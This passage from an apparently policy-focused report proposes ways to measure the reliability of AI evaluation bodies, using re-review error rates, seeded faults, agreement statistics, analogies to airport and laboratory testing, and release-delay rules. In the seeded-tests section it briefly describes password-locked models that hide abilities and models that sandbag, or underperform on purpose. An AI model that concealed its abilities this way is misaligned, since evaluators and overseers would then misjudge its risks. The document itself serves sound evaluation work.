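| Seeded tests | Known faults, fault-free controls and the team's answers | Staff recognise the test cases | An outside organisation prepares them in secret | Inference from airports and laboratories |
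| Problems found after release | Incident reports, bounties, repeat tests | The body says that a missed problem was outside its scope | An outside panel classifies each problem | Bounties published; the rest is an inference |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could check an audit by having a separate auditor repeat it with equivalent access. For an AI model, the developer would have to preserve the version that the first auditor tested. The sample of findings to recheck should include favourable ones, because the patent office missed errors by rechecking mainly its reviewers' objections. The error rate should be the number of errors divided by the number of findings rechecked, unlike in the patent office's formula.

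A small re-review with no errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If a body's true error rate were 10%, the chance of finding no errors in 30 re-reviews would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A rate just below 10% is therefore still plausible. In general, the 95% upper limit *p* after *n* re-reviews without an error solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

| Re-reviews, all without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
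|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A body that tests 12 models a year could recheck all of them and still not rule out an error rate of one in five. It can do better by sampling individual findings. If it reports on ten risks for each model, it has 120 findings a year and could recheck 30 of them.

Findings about the same model aren't fully independent, since one faulty set-up can spoil several. If errors within a model have a correlation of 0.2, 30 findings spread evenly across 12 models carry about as much information as 23 independent ones (30 ÷ 1.3). The upper limit then rises from 9.5% to about 12%.

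Brundage and colleagues also propose measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Raw agreement can be misleading here because most findings will probably be "no concern". If two teams each gave that answer 90% of the time at random, they would agree on 82% of findings (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

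Observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Two teams can also agree because both missed the same problem. If they work independently, the overlap between their results can be used to estimate roughly how many problems remain. Suppose the first team finds 12 problems in a model, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, and the teams have found 14 between them, so about one is probably still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If the teams use similar tests, they will tend to miss the same problems and the estimate will be too low.

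### Seeded tests

A seeded test can measure how often both teams miss a fault, which re-review cannot, because whoever planted the fault knows the right answer. One such test uses a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the user enters a secret phrase. Open Philanthropy cites research in which further training efficiently brought out abilities hidden this way, so a good team with enough access should often succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns the related problem of models that deliberately underperform. A cheaper test is to plant an error in an evaluation's records, such as a grading program that marks successful attacks as failures, and see whether a reviewer notices.

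Suppose a body finds 16 of 20 seeded faults. Its observed detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If the true rate were 56%, the body would have a 2.5% chance of finding 16 or more faults, and if it were 94%, the body would have the same chance of finding 16 or fewer.

| Seeded faults found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
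| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Year-to-year comparisons are just as uncertain. If the body finds 16 of 20 faults one year and 12 of 20 the next, the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30 on Fisher's exact test).

Testers who raised the alarm about everything would find every seeded fault, so the body also needs fault-free controls. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the four possible outcomes in airport screening, where a bag may be dangerous or harmless and the screener may stop it or let it through. Signal detection theory combines them into one measure of how well somebody can tell the two apart:

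*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of faults found, *F* is the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A team that finds 80% of faults and flags 10% of sound cases has a *d′* of 2.1. A team that finds 90% of faults but flags half of the sound cases has a *d′* of 1.3. The second team finds more faults because it flags cases more readily, even though it is worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

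### What happened at airports and medical laboratories

Airports have used seeded tests for years. A system called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, bombs or knives to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. Screeners are more likely to overlook real weapons because they are so rare, and the test images also counter this by making threats appear more often. Many airports must retrain screeners who find too few of the test images.

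Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied projected threat images at a European airport where screeners found 88% of them. The 51 professional screeners who rated 600 images judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or showed a situation that made no sense. The share was 65% when the system projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag. The true detection rate may therefore be lower than 88%, because people can learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. A seeded AI model could have the same problem if its planted fault looked artificial.

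It is also difficult to keep tests secret. The US Transportation Security Administration tests screeners by sending people through checkpoints with forbidden items. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that when a contractor took over these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests by local staff, according to officials. The officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports had struggled to find people whom screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed over the next six months, after headquarters discussed the results with local managers.

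Nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no data from the projected images in fiscal year 2013, partly because of software problems with new machines. An AI evaluation body should publish how many seeded tests it planned as well as how many it completed.

The choice of seeded faults also matters, because an AI evaluation body that seeded only familiar ones would learn little about the dangers that concern it most. In a 2019 follow-up, GAO found that one of the agency's two testing offices used official risk assessments to choose its tests, while the other relied largely on professional judgement.

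US law requires medical laboratories to take proficiency tests. For most of the tests covered, an approved outside programme sends each laboratory five samples three times a year, and the laboratory must get at least 80% right each time. A pass on so few samples is limited evidence of accuracy, because a laboratory that gets only 60% right on average would still pass about one round in three by luck.

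Laboratory staff also know which samples are tests. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) describes a study in which they didn't know, because drug-treatment clinics sent prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing amphetamines ranged from 19% to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. This is a strong argument for hiding seeded tests among an evaluator's ordinary work.

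### Problems found after release

Once a developer releases a model, far more people will try to misuse or break it than could test it beforehand. An evaluation body should record every serious problem found within a year of release and have an outside panel classify it. A problem counts as the body's error if the body tested for it and missed it, but not if the body never claimed to test for that risk or the developer added new tools later. The AI Security Institute's early post recommends testing again after significant changes like these.

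Popular models will attract more reports, just as widely used drugs do, so a simple count would penalise the body for testing successful products. Open Philanthropy suggests the more active method of offering bounties to people who beat the evaluation scores that companies report. If an outsider soon gets a much higher score from the same model, the original testers probably didn't draw out its full ability. For dangerous abilities, the body would have to restrict the bounty to vetted people or use harmless substitute tasks.

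### Budgets, bonuses and unfinished tests

| Measure | Data needed | How someone could game it | Safeguard | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and pay independent of output | Funding rules, pay and promotion criteria | Managers reward high totals informally | Publish the criteria and survey staff anonymously | Independence from results published; independence from output is an inference |
| Late or incomplete testing counts against release | Test plan, log of delays and causes | A developer stalls and blames the body, or the body stalls to block a release | Treat delays according to their cause; allow a quick appeal | Published in part |

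Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on the audit's result. They add that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same company. The patent office's experience suggests that pay should not depend on the number of cases finished either. A government could give the body a fixed budget for several years, based on the number of models it expects to test rather than the number it completes.

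Some rewards for promptness may be safe if testers still have the same number of hours for each model. The patent office's bonuses for prompt work seem to have been safe. An AI evaluation body could reward starting tests soon after getting full access, or delivering the report soon after the last test.

Making unfinished tests count against a release would do much more to protect testing time, but it would require powers that neither the EU's AI Act nor the US executive order provides. A law would have to define the models it covers, require their developers to notify the body and give it full access, and forbid release until the body reports or a final date passes. It would also need penalties, an appeal process and enough money for the body to meet its deadlines. If it covered only public releases, developers could still use an untested model internally.

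Lawmakers would then have to decide what happens if the final date arrives before the tests are complete. The outcome should depend on what caused the delay, because a single default would invite abuse. The developer could stall until the date passed if approval were automatic, and the body could block a model indefinitely by leaving the tests unfinished if refusal were automatic.

| Why testing is unfinished | What should happen |
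|---|---|
| The developer gave access late or changed the model | The final date moves by the number of days lost |
| Early results were alarming and need more work | The body may extend the window once and must publish its reasons |
| The body worked too slowly | The developer may release the model with safeguards suited to the untested risk |

Without the second rule, the time limit would do the most harm when a test revealed an unexpected danger. The NRC's fee caps have the same weakness.

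A weaker version of this rule would not require a ban. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors treat a company's refusal to give access without good reason as evidence against it, as financial auditors already do. Testers could assume that a model has any dangerous ability they could not test for, and the developer would then need safeguards appropriate to that ability. Governments could also refuse to buy models that lack completed tests. Brundage and colleagues describe such purchasing rules as a possible middle ground between inaction and a general mandate, though the rules would not affect developers that don't sell to governments.

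### Objections to the measures

Twelve models a year are too few to give reliable rates, whatever formula is used. Sampling findings instead of models helps, as does combining results from several bodies. The International Network has ten members. If each took 20 seeded tests and together they found 160 of the 200 faults, the interval around 80% would narrow to about 74% to 85%. That rate would describe the members as a group and could hide a weak one. Combining several years of results is less useful because models and testing methods change so quickly that an old result may be a poor guide to current work. Publishing the interval beside every rate is the main protection against punishing a body for two unlucky misses.

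Delay is a more serious problem if the model would prevent harm, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do. Trusted partners could use such a model while testing continued, much as they can under the US framework. An update that repairs a dangerous fault should go out immediately and be tested afterwards. These exceptions wouldn't help when the benefit depends on wide public use, so some delays would still do harm. Delay is easier to justify for a model with new abilities than for one that closely resembles its predecessors.

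The cost looks manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit matching today's best practice costs about $300,000 to $600,000. Twelve audits a year would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million, and rechecking a quarter of the findings might add $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The total is a small fraction of what the FDA's drug centre spent on reviewing new drug applications in 2000. Deeper audits would cost $1 million or more each. The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve, since every expert who repeats an old test is unavailable for a new one.

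Evaluators might also become overcautious, especially if an unfinished test can hold up a release and they expect blame only for missed dangers. Testing them on fault-free controls would show whether they tend to raise false alarms. A rising share of inconclusive findings would also suggest overcaution, though it could equally mean that developers were giving less time or access. The body should publish the reasons for inconclusive findings, and the re-review team should check some of these findings to see whether there was already enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

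### A scorecard for an invented body

If an evaluation body tests 12 models in a year and reports on ten risks for each, it makes 120 findings, and its annual scorecard could fit on one page.

| Measure | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Working days with full access, all models | 9, 12, 17, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 24, 26, 30, 34 | Three windows were below the 20-day minimum |
| Clock stops | 31 days: 22 due to developers, 9 due to the body | Most lost time was outside the body's control |
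| Planned tests completed | 91% by number, 82% by planned hours | The body mostly dropped longer tests |
| Expert hours per model | Median 310, range 90 to 620 | For information only, no target |
| "Could not conclude" | 14 of 120 findings: 9 for lack of time, 5 for lack of access | All 9 time-related cases came from the three short windows |
| Errors in random re-review | 2 of 30 (7%) | 95% interval 1% to 22% |
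| Seeded faults found | 16 of 20 (80%) | 95% interval 56% to 94% |
| Fault-free controls wrongly flagged | 2 of 20 (10%) | 95% interval 1% to 32% |
| Problems found within a year in the previous year's 12 models | 3, of which the outside panel judged 1 a missed fault | Includes only problems that somebody reported |
| Models released before testing finished | 3 of 12 | The same three models with short windows |
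| Pay or budget linked to number of evaluations | None | Confirmed by an outside auditor |

The re-review's estimated error rate of 7% is compatible with the seeded tests' estimated miss rate of 20%, because the miss rate covers only findings that involve a real danger. If one finding in ten involves a real danger, missing 20% of those dangers produces errors in 2% of all findings. Wrongly flagging 10% of the other findings adds 9%. The expected total is 11%, well within the re-review's interval.

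The separate rows are more useful than a single overall grade, in which prompt reports could make up for missed dangers. The rows also point to different remedies. The body needs to negotiate earlier access to some models, which hiring more staff would not achieve. It should also examine each of the four seeded faults it missed to find out why, since the reasons may have nothing to do with time.
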